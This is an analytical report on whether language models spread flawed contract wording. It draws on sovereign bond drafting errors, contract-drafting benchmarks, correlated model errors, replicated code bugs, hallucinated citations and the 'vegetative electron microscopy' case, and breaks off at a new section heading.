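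The damages clauses in acquisition agreements also met all three conditions. Glenn West noticed the faults, buyers stood to gain from removing them, and the campaign gave other lawyers a version to follow.

The conditions fit other cases less well. States that dropped the mandatory law exception after 2014 followed the market without any obvious gain, since they gave up protection against holdouts. The over-broad pari passu clause should have declined along with the other two slips, because the same experts could notice it and the same clients would benefit from fixing it, but it barely did. It is also too easy to explain a lasting error afterwards by saying that nobody noticed it. For example, most bonds still prevent a majority from cancelling an acceleration until the state has cured the default. Inattention is the likely reason, but the main evidence for it is that the clause is still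 there.

When firms can follow others, errors also spread more easily. English-law bonds contained about one more piece of wording that favours the state than comparable New York-law bonds, although the estimate is only weakly significant. Scott and colleagues suggest that centralized drafting makes both such wording and repairs easier for a firm to adopt.

In *Contract Hazards*, Choi and colleagues argue that deeply embedded terms resist major change unless a dramatic shock hits the market. The pari passu clause fits this account, since the New York ruling made everybody notice it and gave many states a reason to act. The account doesn't explain why the two other slips quietly became less common, perhaps because they could be corrected without a market-wide change.

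### A simple model of error and repair

The number of faulty contracts depends on how often drafters make new mistakes, as well as on the conditions for repair. Scott and colleagues describe the frequency of slips as a balance between novices who introduce them and experts who remove them. A small model describes this balance more precisely.

Suppose that each year a share *m* of sound contracts acquires an error, and a share *c* of faulty contracts loses it. If *f* is the faulty share of all contracts, the yearly change in *f* is *m*(1 − *f*) − *cf*. The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, at

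*f* = *m* / (*m* + *c*).

If the rate of new mistakes, *m*, is 0.5% and the rate of repair, *c*, is 8%, the faulty share settles near 6%. With the same *m* but a *c* of 0.5%, the faulty share settles at 50%. Drafters make new mistakes at the same low rate in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to how often mistakes are repaired.

The two cases also differ in speed. The gap between the current share and the final one shrinks by a fraction *m* + *c* each year, so it halves in about eight years in the first case and about 69 in the second. The modern sovereign bond market is only a little over 30 years old, so a slowly repaired error could still be far from its final share.

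The bond data give a rough idea of realistic rates. The midpoints of the early and recent samples are about 28.5 years apart. If each slip declined by a constant percentage every year, the over-broad negative pledge fell by about 8% a year, the cross-default slip by 3%, and the over-broad pari passu clause by 0.5%. For the negative pledge, (3 / 30.7)^(1/28.5) is about 0.92, so the faulty share each year was about 92% of the previous year's.

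These rates are repairs minus new errors, so the true repair rates must be higher if drafters were still making the mistake. The table shows what the true rates would be if *m* were 0.5%.

| Slip | Net removal per year | Repair rate needed if *m* is 0.5% | Share at which it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-broad negative pledge | 8% | 17% | 3% |
| Over-broad cross-default clause | 3% | 6% | 8% |
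| Over-broad pari passu clause | 0.5% | 1.1% | 32% |

Nobody has measured *m*, so its value is an assumption. The net rates are also uncertain. Only three of the 100 recent bonds had the negative pledge slip. If one had, the rate would be about 11% a year, and if six had, it would be under 6%. The frequency of the pari passu slip changed so little that its true net rate could be zero.

The same arithmetic can describe wording that spreads. The share of bonds in which the state decides what counts as a manifest error rose from 20% to 67%. If nobody ever removed that wording, about 3% of the bonds still without it acquired it each year, six times the rate assumed for slips.

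The puzzle about the pari passu slip may come partly from how the researchers counted. *Variation in Boilerplate* lists 24 states that moved to a safer or more standard clause after October 2014, and reports that 18 of them, including Mexico in November 2014, limited it to "external indebtedness". But Scott and colleagues treat Mexico's clause of February 2015 as over-broad because it used the term without referring to a definition. The same state could therefore count as narrowing its clause in one study and as making a slip in the other.

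The model also assumes that *m* and *c* stay constant, but a round of repairs can introduce many new errors at once, as Mexico's revision seems to have done. An average of 0.5% a year could therefore come from two decades with little change, followed by a few years in which lawyers removed many old errors and introduced almost as many new ones.

Contracts also don't acquire errors independently. A drafter is more likely to pick a faulty precedent if faulty ones are common, so *m* should rise as an error spreads. If many drafters rely on the same template, one mistake in it can reach all their later contracts within a single round of deals. A correction to the template can spread just as fast if the drafters return to it instead of copying from their own last deal.

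## Do language models repeat the flaws of the contracts they learned from?

A language model that many lawyers use could spread a flaw just as a shared template can. Judging how likely this is for old flaws involves three questions: whether models write conventional wording, whether they reproduce known errors, and whether different models make the same mistakes. These questions are separate because conventional wording is often sound, and several models can share a mistake that no lawyer ever made. Researchers have useful evidence on conventional wording and shared mistakes, but little on known errors in contracts.

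### Conventional wording

In May 2025 Ken Adams saw a LinkedIn post that praised ChatGPT's "Deep Research" feature for drafting contracts. A screenshot showed the opening of a confidentiality agreement, with a "WHEREAS", a "NOW, THEREFORE" and a statement that the parties had given consideration (something of value in return for the other's promises). Adams argues in LegalSifter's *AI Contract Drafting* (2025) that the tool had recycled "the dreck that's out there".

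The evidence is one screenshot, and Adams promotes templates that compete with such tools. Archaic style is not a legal error, since a contract that opens with "WHEREAS" can be just as binding as one that doesn't. Adams agrees that these formulas are standard in mainstream drafting. So the example shows that a model wrote what lawyers usually write, but it doesn't show that the model copied a defect.

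An older experiment produced contracts in a different style. In *Generative Contracts*, Williams asked GPT-4 for 13 types of contract, using short prompts that any consumer could write. Most were only a page or two long and contained little legalese. Williams considered them enforceable but noticed gaps, such as a commercial lease that did not mention subleasing. Most leases cover subleasing, so the model can't have copied this omission from the typical lease. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the contracts were one scholar's examples, not a graded test.

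Another early finding fits the worry about copying better. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) quotes Giampieri's 2024 conclusion that model-drafted contracts were formulaic, and that some included clauses that were "redundant or inapplicable in a given legal system". One would expect a drafter who pastes without checking to include clauses that belong to another country's law.

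Newer tests measure quality more than style. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a LegalBenchmarks.ai study that compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers averaging ten years' experience. On 30 drafting tasks, the lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, and the best lawyer reached 70%.

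The tools and the lawyers made different mistakes. When a task called for a 10% penalty, every tool wrote 10%, but one lawyer wrote 9%. In another task, some details about the parties were in a screenshot, and only the human lawyer extracted them completely. If models make fewer numerical errors, later drafters will have fewer new ones to copy.

*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* is less encouraging, though it tested only small, inexpensive models. Of the 8,869 clauses they wrote, 41% were ready to use or generally safe, 36% were ambiguous or risky, and 23% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses fell into the worst class. The grading was strict because each clause received scores for nine qualities and only the worst score counted. If each quality had an independent 10% chance of a poor score, 61% of clauses would receive a poor grade. A panel of three models, including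 one of the four under test, graded the clauses, and people reviewed about a tenth of the results.

Many of the weak clauses were faulty because they left out something that a standard clause would contain, which is roughly the opposite of copying the standard text's flaws. One provided that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties" but named no law or court. Another capped a provider's liability without the usual exceptions for fraud and breaches of confidentiality.

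The models did best on wording that was standardized, repetitive and common in training data. This doesn't show that they avoid inherited flaws, because the models that graded them were probably trained on similar contracts and might not mark a common defect as an error.

### Predicting a hidden term

Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides the best evidence on how strongly models lean towards the usual term. It studies whether readers can work out what a contract would have provided on a point it doesn't cover. The researchers took three contracts from American court files: a talent agency's agreement with a rapper, a law firm's fee agreement with an injured worker, and a supply contract between a bottle maker and a tea company. They hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. In the rapper's contract, for example, the hidden clause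 let the agency keep its commission if a show was cancelled, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.

The researchers showed the rest of the contract to 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six leading models, and asked them to choose one of four answers. They ran each model 20 times. They also tested the models with only the contract's title, and with a version of the contract rewritten to favour the opposite party.

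| Reader and condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Models with the contract | 88% |
| Models with only the title | 68% |
| Models with the contract's direction reversed | 60% |

The models' scores fell from 88% to 68% without the contract, which shows that they used its text. Even then, they did far better than chance because they knew what such contracts usually provide. That general knowledge accounts for 43 of the 63 percentage points by which they beat guessing when they had the contract. This agrees with Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations.

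The results varied widely between the contracts. For the fee agreement and the bottle contract, the models did no worse without the text. For the rapper's contract, which was apparently less typical, their accuracy fell to just above chance.

The result for the reversed contracts is harder to interpret. Hoffman explains in *Contract MadLibs* that the models changed their predictions to incorrect ones, which implies that the original hidden clause still counted as the right answer. If so, the 60% measures how often the models kept to an answer that a reader guided only by the text should mostly have abandoned. Arbel and Hoffman do call the models "excessively obstinate" in this condition, but elsewhere they use the same 60% to estimate accuracy on unusual deals, which does not seem to follow.

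A larger test gives better evidence on unusual deals. The researchers hid one clause in each of 119 contracts that companies had filed with the SEC, mostly in 2026, and the same six models chose the right answer 87% of the time. Two of the models had training data that ended in August 2025, before companies filed 112 of these contracts. Those two did as well on the 112 as on all 119, so they were not recalling the documents.

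The models' accuracy was 98% for promissory notes and 95% for credit agreements, which tend to follow templates, but only 61% for indemnification terms, which the parties negotiate more. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal rule, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that rule. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One was a licence that let the licensee pass its rights on to anybody without asking the licensor.

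These figures are rough because a model decided which clauses counted as usual, and a model also wrote the questions. Arbel and Hoffman call the classification suggestive. They also note that the models did better on unusual terms than any human group in the study. But the people answered questions about only the three original contracts, so the comparison means little.

Lawyers also tend to assume that a contract contains the usual term. In the bottle contract, the hidden clause required the tea company to pay for bottles that the supplier had produced based on a forecast. 37.5% of the lawyers got this right, compared with 61.6% of the public. Many of the lawyers assumed that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which they thought was normal in the industry.

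It can be reasonable to choose the usual term even when the contract contains evidence against it. Suppose 95 out of 100 licences require the licensor's consent before the licensee can pass on its rights. One of the other five contains hints that are five times as likely to appear in licences without this requirement. Given those hints, the odds that it requires consent are still 95 to 25, a probability of about 79%, so a careful reader would wrongly assume that it does.

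### Why predicting a term differs from drafting one

A drafter doesn't have to guess, because a client who wants freely transferable rights can ask for them. The lawyer or model should then write that clause, whatever other licences provide. Arbel and Hoffman did not test whether models follow such instructions. Their readers also picked from four prepared answers, and Hoffman acknowledges that recognising a term is easier than drafting it.

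The scoring also makes copied errors hard to study, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the parties wrote, whether or not the clause works. If researchers hid the clause on cancelling an acceleration in a sovereign bond, the best prediction would include the faulty cure condition, because most recent bonds contain it. The model would score a point for wording that would repeat the error if a lawyer used it in a new bond.

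Mik (2026) argues in *Contractual Deepfakes* that because models reproduce popular word patterns, the contracts they generate may be enforceable but unsuitable for the transaction. Mik reports no experiment, and the paper's claim that models cannot reason is hard to reconcile with the gap-filling results, since the models' predictions changed when the contract changed. But even a model that reasons well can't tailor a clause to facts the user leaves out, so it will have to fall back on usual terms.

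### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The gap-filling results suggest that models often share weaknesses, so a flaw could spread among users of different models, and comparing their drafts would often fail to expose it. Across pairs of the six models, the average correlation between errors was 0.54, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same contracts.

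Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what such a number means in practice. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two models each have an error rate of 13%, about the average in the test of 119 contracts, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1.7% of cases. With a correlation of 0.54, both are wrong in about 7.8%. So when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, rather than the 13% expected by chance.

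All six models missed the same five of the 119 contracts. If their errors were independent, the chance of all six missing a given contract would be one in 200,000 at those error rates. Hard questions would produce some shared failures in any group of readers, but the models also tended to choose the same wrong answer. All six chose the same one in two of the five contracts, and in the other three they split four to two or five to one.

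Models can share an error that they did not inherit from older contracts. In 84 runs on the bottle contract, models correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, but in none of those runs did they correctly identify the price the supplier could charge. In 81 of them, the model chose the contract price, which appeared prominently in the first section. The hidden clause allowed the supplier to choose between current prices and the cost of materials plus storage.

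Tests outside law have found similar overlaps. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 older models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Every model missed the same 160 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. A few of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, but models with unrelated errors would be unlikely to agree this closely.

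*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models also made more similar errors. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although they had no publicly known connection. This may be because better models stop making the easy mistakes, so the questions they still miss are those that mislead nearly every model.

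Choosing models from different developers seems to do less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open models from five families to read whether each model judged a statement to be true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

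The formula helps explain this. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false statements get past both models. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. Using a more accurate model therefore helps more than using one from a different family, including when one model checks another's draft.

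These studies used questions with a single right answer, so the percentages don't apply to drafting, where two models could express the same defect in different words. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* gave all four of its models the same prompts, so researchers could use its data to measure how often the models failed on the same prompt.

### Bugs that come back in computer code

No study found for this report asked models to write a type of contract clause with a known historical flaw and counted how often the flaw returned. Nor did any test whether models repeat contract wording that a change in the law has made obsolete. The closest parallel that has been measured is in computer code.

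In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) selected 546 real bugs that programmers had fixed by changing existing lines in open-source Java programs. For each bug, they gave a model the code before the faulty line and asked it to continue. They then compared the first line the model wrote with both the faulty original and the corrected version.

In one example, a program compares two shapes, *p1* and *p2*, and must read the outline of each. The original programmer wrote code that read the outline of *p1* twice. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when it completed the code.

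Across the 546 tasks, the seven models each produced an average of about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy completions, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o. These averages imply that a typical model reproduced the exact old bug in about 66 tasks, or one in eight. GPT-4 was right in 12.27% of the tasks, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code.

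The models may have produced the identical bugs because they memorised the faulty code, which remains in public archives alongside the fixes. Or they may have made the same mistake as the original programmer independently, since it is easy to write *p1* where *p2* belongs. The published comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for contracts because cleaning up old documents would help only if the model had learned the error from them.

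The study also covered models that are now old, and it tested quick completion of a single line. Guo and colleagues mention that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, perform well but are too slow for that use. But a lawyer who asks for a clause can wait a minute. The researchers couldn't run the completed lines, so they judged them by their resemblance to the two known versions. Some of the other "bugs" may have been harmless.

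Language models might repeat flaws more or less often in contracts than in code. A programmer who fixes a bug usually replaces the faulty line in the current version of the program, and often finds the bug because the program fails a test. Mik points out that contracts cannot be run before the parties sign them. A defective clause may therefore remain the most common version, as the condition on cancelling an acceleration has, and a model's training data would then contain the faulty wording far more often than the sound wording. But the model may also have learned from articles that criticise the clause.

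There is some evidence that models can recognise legal defects. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai test, AI tools warned that a penalty clause might be unenforceable under New York law, but the lawyers did not. Across the tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of drafts, general tools in 55% and lawyers in none. This comparison may be unfair to the lawyers, who might raise such a concern in conversation instead of writing it into a draft. Still, the results suggest that a model can identify a problem with a clause and write it anyway when asked.

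### A direct test for contract clauses

To test this directly, researchers could ask several models to draft a clause that has known faulty versions, repeat the request many times, and compare how often each version appears in the drafts and in signed contracts. Sovereign bonds are a good place to start because Scott and colleagues have already counted the errors. The test should include both common and rare errors, since a model that just produces the usual wording would repeat the common ones and leave out the rare ones.

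| What the model does | Cancelling an acceleration requires a cure | Over-broad cross-default clause |
|---|---|---|
| Matches signed bonds from 2020–22 | 86% | 11% |
| Always writes the most common version | 100% | 0% |
| Avoids both errors | 0% | 0% |

With 200 drafts from each model, the measured frequencies would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The figures for signed bonds are less certain because they come from only 100 contracts. They are also only a rough guide to a model's training data, which doesn't contain a representative sample of bonds.

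The requests should vary in how much they reveal. A bare request for an events-of-default clause would show what the model writes by default. A second version could explain that a majority of holders must be able to cancel an acceleration during restructuring talks. If the error then disappears, the model can draft the clause correctly when told its purpose. A third version could supply a faulty precedent, as a law firm's own library might. The researchers should also ask each model separately whether the faulty clause has a problem. If a model can explain the defect but still writes it, prompting it to review its own draft would help more than better training data.

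Lawyers would have to classify the drafts, since a phrase search would miss reworded defects, and they would have to do so without knowing which model wrote each draft or whether it came from a signed bond. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* used a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose the most likely words more consistently, so 200 drafts produced that way could be nearly identical and would reveal little about what else the model might write. A realistic test would use the settings of commercial drafting products and phrase each request in several ways.

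The same method could measure whether models keep using outdated wording. By 2016, few issuers still used the pari passu wording with "payment". If models asked to draft a new bond today used it much more often than current issuers do, they would be behind the market. But the pari passu clause is so famous that models have probably learned the criticism along with the wording. Obscure flaws, such as Uruguay's requirement to deposit every overdue payment first, would better test whether models repeat errors that few people have written about.

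## Can an error travel from a model into practice and back into training?

A faulty clause in a model's draft does no lasting harm if a lawyer deletes it. For the clause to become as entrenched as the cure condition in sovereign bonds, a lawyer must accept the draft, the parties must sign it, and later drafters or models must be able to find the contract. A later model may then learn the clause in training, or retrieve it from a firm's library as a precedent for the next deal.

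| Step | What could stop the error | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the clause | A sound template, or a request that explains the clause's purpose | Minutes |
| Lawyers accept it and the parties sign | Careful review by either side | Days to months |
| The contract enters a firm's library | Somebody who decides which documents to keep | Up to a few days |
| The contract enters a public archive | Confidentiality, since most private parties never publish their contracts | Days to months |
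| A later model trains on it | Filtering, or a much larger number of sound versions | Several months to more than a year |
| A later model retrieves it from the library | A better precedent in the same library | Until the next similar deal |

The delays are estimates. Much of the evidence about these steps comes from scientific publishing, where the texts are public and anyone can search them for an odd phrase.

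### Getting past the people who check

Language models sometimes invent references, combining a plausible title with real authors and a real journal. A reader can usually identify one with a single search, so an invented reference in a published paper suggests that nobody looked it up.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined about 742,000 citations in papers from six computational linguistics conferences held in 2024 and 2025. The researchers checked suspicious references by hand and found invented ones in about 300 papers. The citation counts imply a total of nearly 18,000 papers, so about 1.7% were affected. This is a minimum, because the first screening may have missed some invented references. A similar check of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, one of which had seven. All 30 were in the most recent papers,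 and at one conference the number rose sharply between 2025 and 2026.

Neither study could count the invented references that authors and reviewers removed before publication, so the figures don't show how well the checking works. It is also unclear whether errors in contracts would be caught more or less often. Both sides usually have lawyers who read at least the negotiated parts, and their clients have money at stake. But no database lists which clauses work, so a lawyer could read a faulty clause closely and still approve it.

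An invented reference can also turn up in many papers. In the post *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript submitted in late 2025 to a journal he edits. It cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. When he searched for the title, he found it credited to himself and a real co-author, in a different journal and dated 2022. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary of the post (2026), a growing number of papers treat the non-existent article as a source.

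Authors may not have needed to copy the reference from one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a later analysis of the same case, which found that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two authors who asked a model for sources on the same subject could therefore get the same title independently. Williamson's two examples point that way, because an author who copies a reference normally copies the journal and page numbers along with the title. The case is good evidence that an error made by models can reach many publications, but it is less clear how much of the spread was due to copying.

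The same problem complicates tracing errors in contracts. If a new flaw appeared in the contracts of twenty law firms, the firms might have copied it from one another, or they might all have used the same model. Even if they used different models, the flaw could still have come from the models, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Authors were copying references carelessly long before language models. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it, while the rest probably copy the reference from another bibliography. Elsevier's guidelines for authors once used a made-up reference as a formatting example. Web of Science showed 398 citations to it by October 2017, according to *The mystery of the phantom reference*. Many of the citing authors presumably wrote over the sample text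 and forgot to delete the example, much as a lawyer might leave another company's name in a reused contract.

Publishers can punish carelessness. For example, Tay reports that the preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output. Contracts have no comparable gatekeeper, since the SEC does not check whether the clauses in companies' filings work.

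### How much AI-written text is in public archives?

AI developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 of these scans and estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

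The researchers corrected these estimates for AI detectors' mistakes. They measured how often the detectors flagged human writing on pages from before 2022, when models wrote hardly any of the web, and how often the detectors missed AI text in collections of documents whose origin was known.

The correction matters because a study without it reached a much lower figure. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing in 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. For English-only pages a month later, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%. Both teams used the same open detector, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged without adjusting for its errors.

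Missed AI text is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Pew Research Center, which published the simpler study, reports that scans from before ChatGPT suggest the detector wrongly flags about 1% of human pages. At that rate, if 32.8% of pages contained AI text and the detector flagged only 10%, it would have missed about 70% of the pages with AI text. The teams probably also differed in which pages they counted and how strong a signal they required. For instance, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share of pages with AI text is therefore uncertain, though both studies found that it rose steeply.

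The share is higher among new pages, since the web still contains a lot of old material. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 online articles and found that about half of the new ones were written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

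Documents from institutions contain less AI-generated text. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% for .com pages, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. They also cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. These figures measure who or what wrote the text, not how accurate it is. A page that AI has edited may contain fewer mistakes than the original draft.

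The SEC publishes companies' contracts on a .gov site, but the .gov figure covers all kinds of government pages, so it is weak evidence about contracts. Lawyers do seem to draft with AI. Arbel and Hoffman write that courts and practitioners increasingly use it in their daily work, and Melissa Sawyer has described lawyers who assemble merger agreements with it. Neither source gives a number, and even frequent use wouldn't show how much model-written text remains in the signed contract.

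A detector could easily miscount that text. Some detectors look for predictable wording, and standard clauses are very predictable whoever writes them. A model may also reproduce a clause word for word, leaving no trace in the text of how it got there. Researchers could partly solve this with the method Visokay and colleagues used for the web. They could run a detector on SEC contracts filed before 2022 to see how often it flags boilerplate that people wrote, then check whether that rate rises in later filings.

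### Contracts as training data

The SEC's database, EDGAR, is the obvious route from signed contracts to models, because it is free and contains many thousands of agreements. Researchers already use it to test models. Arbel and Hoffman took 145 newly filed agreements from EDGAR, hid a clause in each, and asked models who should win a dispute about it. Contract collections have also served as training material. Arbel and Hoffman mention CUAD, a set of contracts that experts annotated to teach models to review them.

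It is harder to find out how many EDGAR contracts the general-purpose models have learned from. Developers seldom disclose their training data in detail, and a document's presence on the web doesn't guarantee that a model has retained it. For their first three contracts, Arbel and Hoffman used exhibits from PACER, the federal courts' paid archive, because these were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Hoffman considers them "almost certainly absent." When the researchers searched two free copies of court records, they found only the bottle contract, on which the models did worst. A single contract proves little, but its public availability evidently didn't give the models the answer.

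An error would probably take a year or more to get from one model's draft into another model's training, because people must first negotiate, sign and file the contract, and developers must then train a later model on it. Two of the models that Arbel and Hoffman tested in 2026 had training data that ended in August 2025, so neither could have learned a new error from a contract filed after that.

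By then the error would be mixed with a great deal of older text. Arbel and Hoffman call the stock of contracts drafted by people "titanic" when arguing that lawsuits will concern human agreements for years to come, but its size also matters for training. Suppose an archive holds twenty years of contracts, with the same number added each year, and models draft every new one from now on. After 14 months, only about 5.5% of the archive would be model-drafted. A new error in some of those contracts would be rare compared with the older, sound versions of the clause.

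This protection is weaker for new kinds of clause. When collective action clauses arrived in the New York market, lawyers had few older examples to compare them with, and a faulty condition became standard. If models draft the first clauses on a new technology or regulation, there will be no human-written examples to outweigh their mistakes. Older human-written clauses also contain errors, so a model that learns mainly from them may avoid new errors but still repeat old ones.

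Confidentiality keeps most model-written errors out of public archives, but it also hides the corrections that lawyers make in private deals. The contracts that do become public are unrepresentative because they come mostly from listed companies and from parties who ended up in court.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented example of models absorbing an error from an archive is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that appears in scientific papers but describes a technique that doesn't exist. The phrase can be traced to two articles published in the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. In the 1959 article, the left column mentioned "the vegetative cell wall" and the right column, at the same height, mentioned "electron microscopy". Software that digitised the pages read across both columns as if they were one and joined the words.

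The phrase appeared again in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) attributes this to a translation error. The intended term was probably "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

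According to Retraction Watch, the phrase came to public attention in November 2022, when a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed it out in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The chemist posted the comment on PubPeer, a site where readers criticise published research. Another investigator matched the paper to a Telegram advertisement offering places in a list of authors, which suggests that it came from a paper mill, a business that produces fake research for sale. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then searched for the phrase and found more papers containing it, most of them with authors from Iran. He also suggested the misread columns as its source.

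Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, and MDPI corrected the phrase in another paper to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended a 2024 paper, saying that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The sample was bacterial cellulose, which isn't vegetative in any obvious sense, and Elsevier later issued a correction. Experts who assume that a phrase has a meaning can usually think of one, and the editor's explanation resembles the memorandum in which a state's lawyers found a purpose for its riskier pari passu wording after the fact.

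To find out whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several of them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase had most likely come from Common Crawl. They could make this connection only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*.

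The test is good evidence that the models had absorbed the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they got it. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models tend to memorise more, so the difference between them may be partly due to size. The snippets also made the error more likely, because a model that has memorised the badly scanned page should complete it with the phrase. Scientists who want help describing an experiment don't start by entering part of a 1950s article, so the test doesn't show how often models would produce the phrase in ordinary use.

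It also doesn't show that models put the phrase into the 22 papers. They can't have put it into the first two, which appeared before GPT-3. A translation error explains those two well, and it could recur whenever an author or a translation program confuses the two Persian words. In that case, the phrase in the Iranian papers didn't come from the misread columns, and the same nonsense phrase arose twice by coincidence.

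Paper mills could account for some of the later spread, since they reuse text across the papers they sell. Magazinov suspected that a model picked up the phrase from the scanned article and a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the model's output. This would fit the increase in the 2020s, when language models became widely available. But if popular models were the main source, the phrase should appear in papers by researchers all over the world, and most of the papers involve Iranian authors. Models might produce the phrase mainly when they translate from Persian, which would explain the pattern, but so would a translation error made without a language model. Settling the question would require the authors' drafts or their conversations with a chatbot.

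Snoswell and colleagues suggest that the phrase "may now be permanently embedded" in AI systems. This seems too pessimistic, because articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense have been online since early 2025, and newer models can learn from them. The researchers point out that a filter that deleted every page containing the phrase would delete these articles too.

The phrase was also unusually easy to trace because it is three words long, has no legitimate use, and looks wrong to a chemist. A model could learn from thousands of contracts to leave a definition out of a cross-default clause, and repeat the omission in thousands more, but that error would leave no phrase to search for.

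### The shorter route through a firm's library

An error can return to a model much faster if the model retrieves documents from a law firm's own files, because nobody has to retrain the model and the documents don't have to leave the firm. Suppose a lawyer uses a model to draft a supply contract, misses a flaw in the liability clause, and saves the signed version. A month later, a colleague asks for a similar contract. The search software finds the first one and gives it to the model as an example, and the model copies the flaw into the new contract.

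Confidentiality doesn't stop an error from spreading through law firms' own files. If parties sign 400 contracts with the same model-made error and one in twenty becomes public, a later model can train on at most 20 of them, but all 400 may be in law firms' libraries. Both sides' lawyers usually keep a copy of the signed contract, so the error can also reach a firm that didn't use a model for the deal.

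The stock of older contracts also offers less protection because lawyers prefer recent precedents. In the merger agreements that Anderson and Manns traced, the median precedent was about 14 months old. If a firm with the same habits began drafting every contract with a model, half of the precedents it chose 14 months later would be model drafts, compared with 5.5% of the training archive in the earlier example. Software that ranks documents only by similarity would pick older contracts more often, but many firms will want recent deals near the top of the list.

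Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools that look up real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Like earlier studies, Tay found that such tools almost never invent references. But they repeated small errors from the index they searched, such as wrong publication details, and sometimes cited a real paper for a claim it didn't support.

Both problems have counterparts in contracts. A model that retrieves a clause from a firm's library may repeat a flaw in the clause, or it may use a sound clause in a deal where it doesn't fit, as lawyers apparently did when they copied the negative pledge from corporate bonds. Retrieval probably reduces outright inventions, but a lawyer may check a clause less carefully after learning that it came from one of the firm's signed deals, even if a model wrote it for that deal.

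The library is also the easiest place to remove an error. A firm can correct a template or delete a bad precedent in an afternoon, and the model will immediately stop retrieving the faulty version. But the firm first has to know that the clause is faulty, and it can't remove the copies in other firms' files.

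## What does training on AI-written text do to an error?

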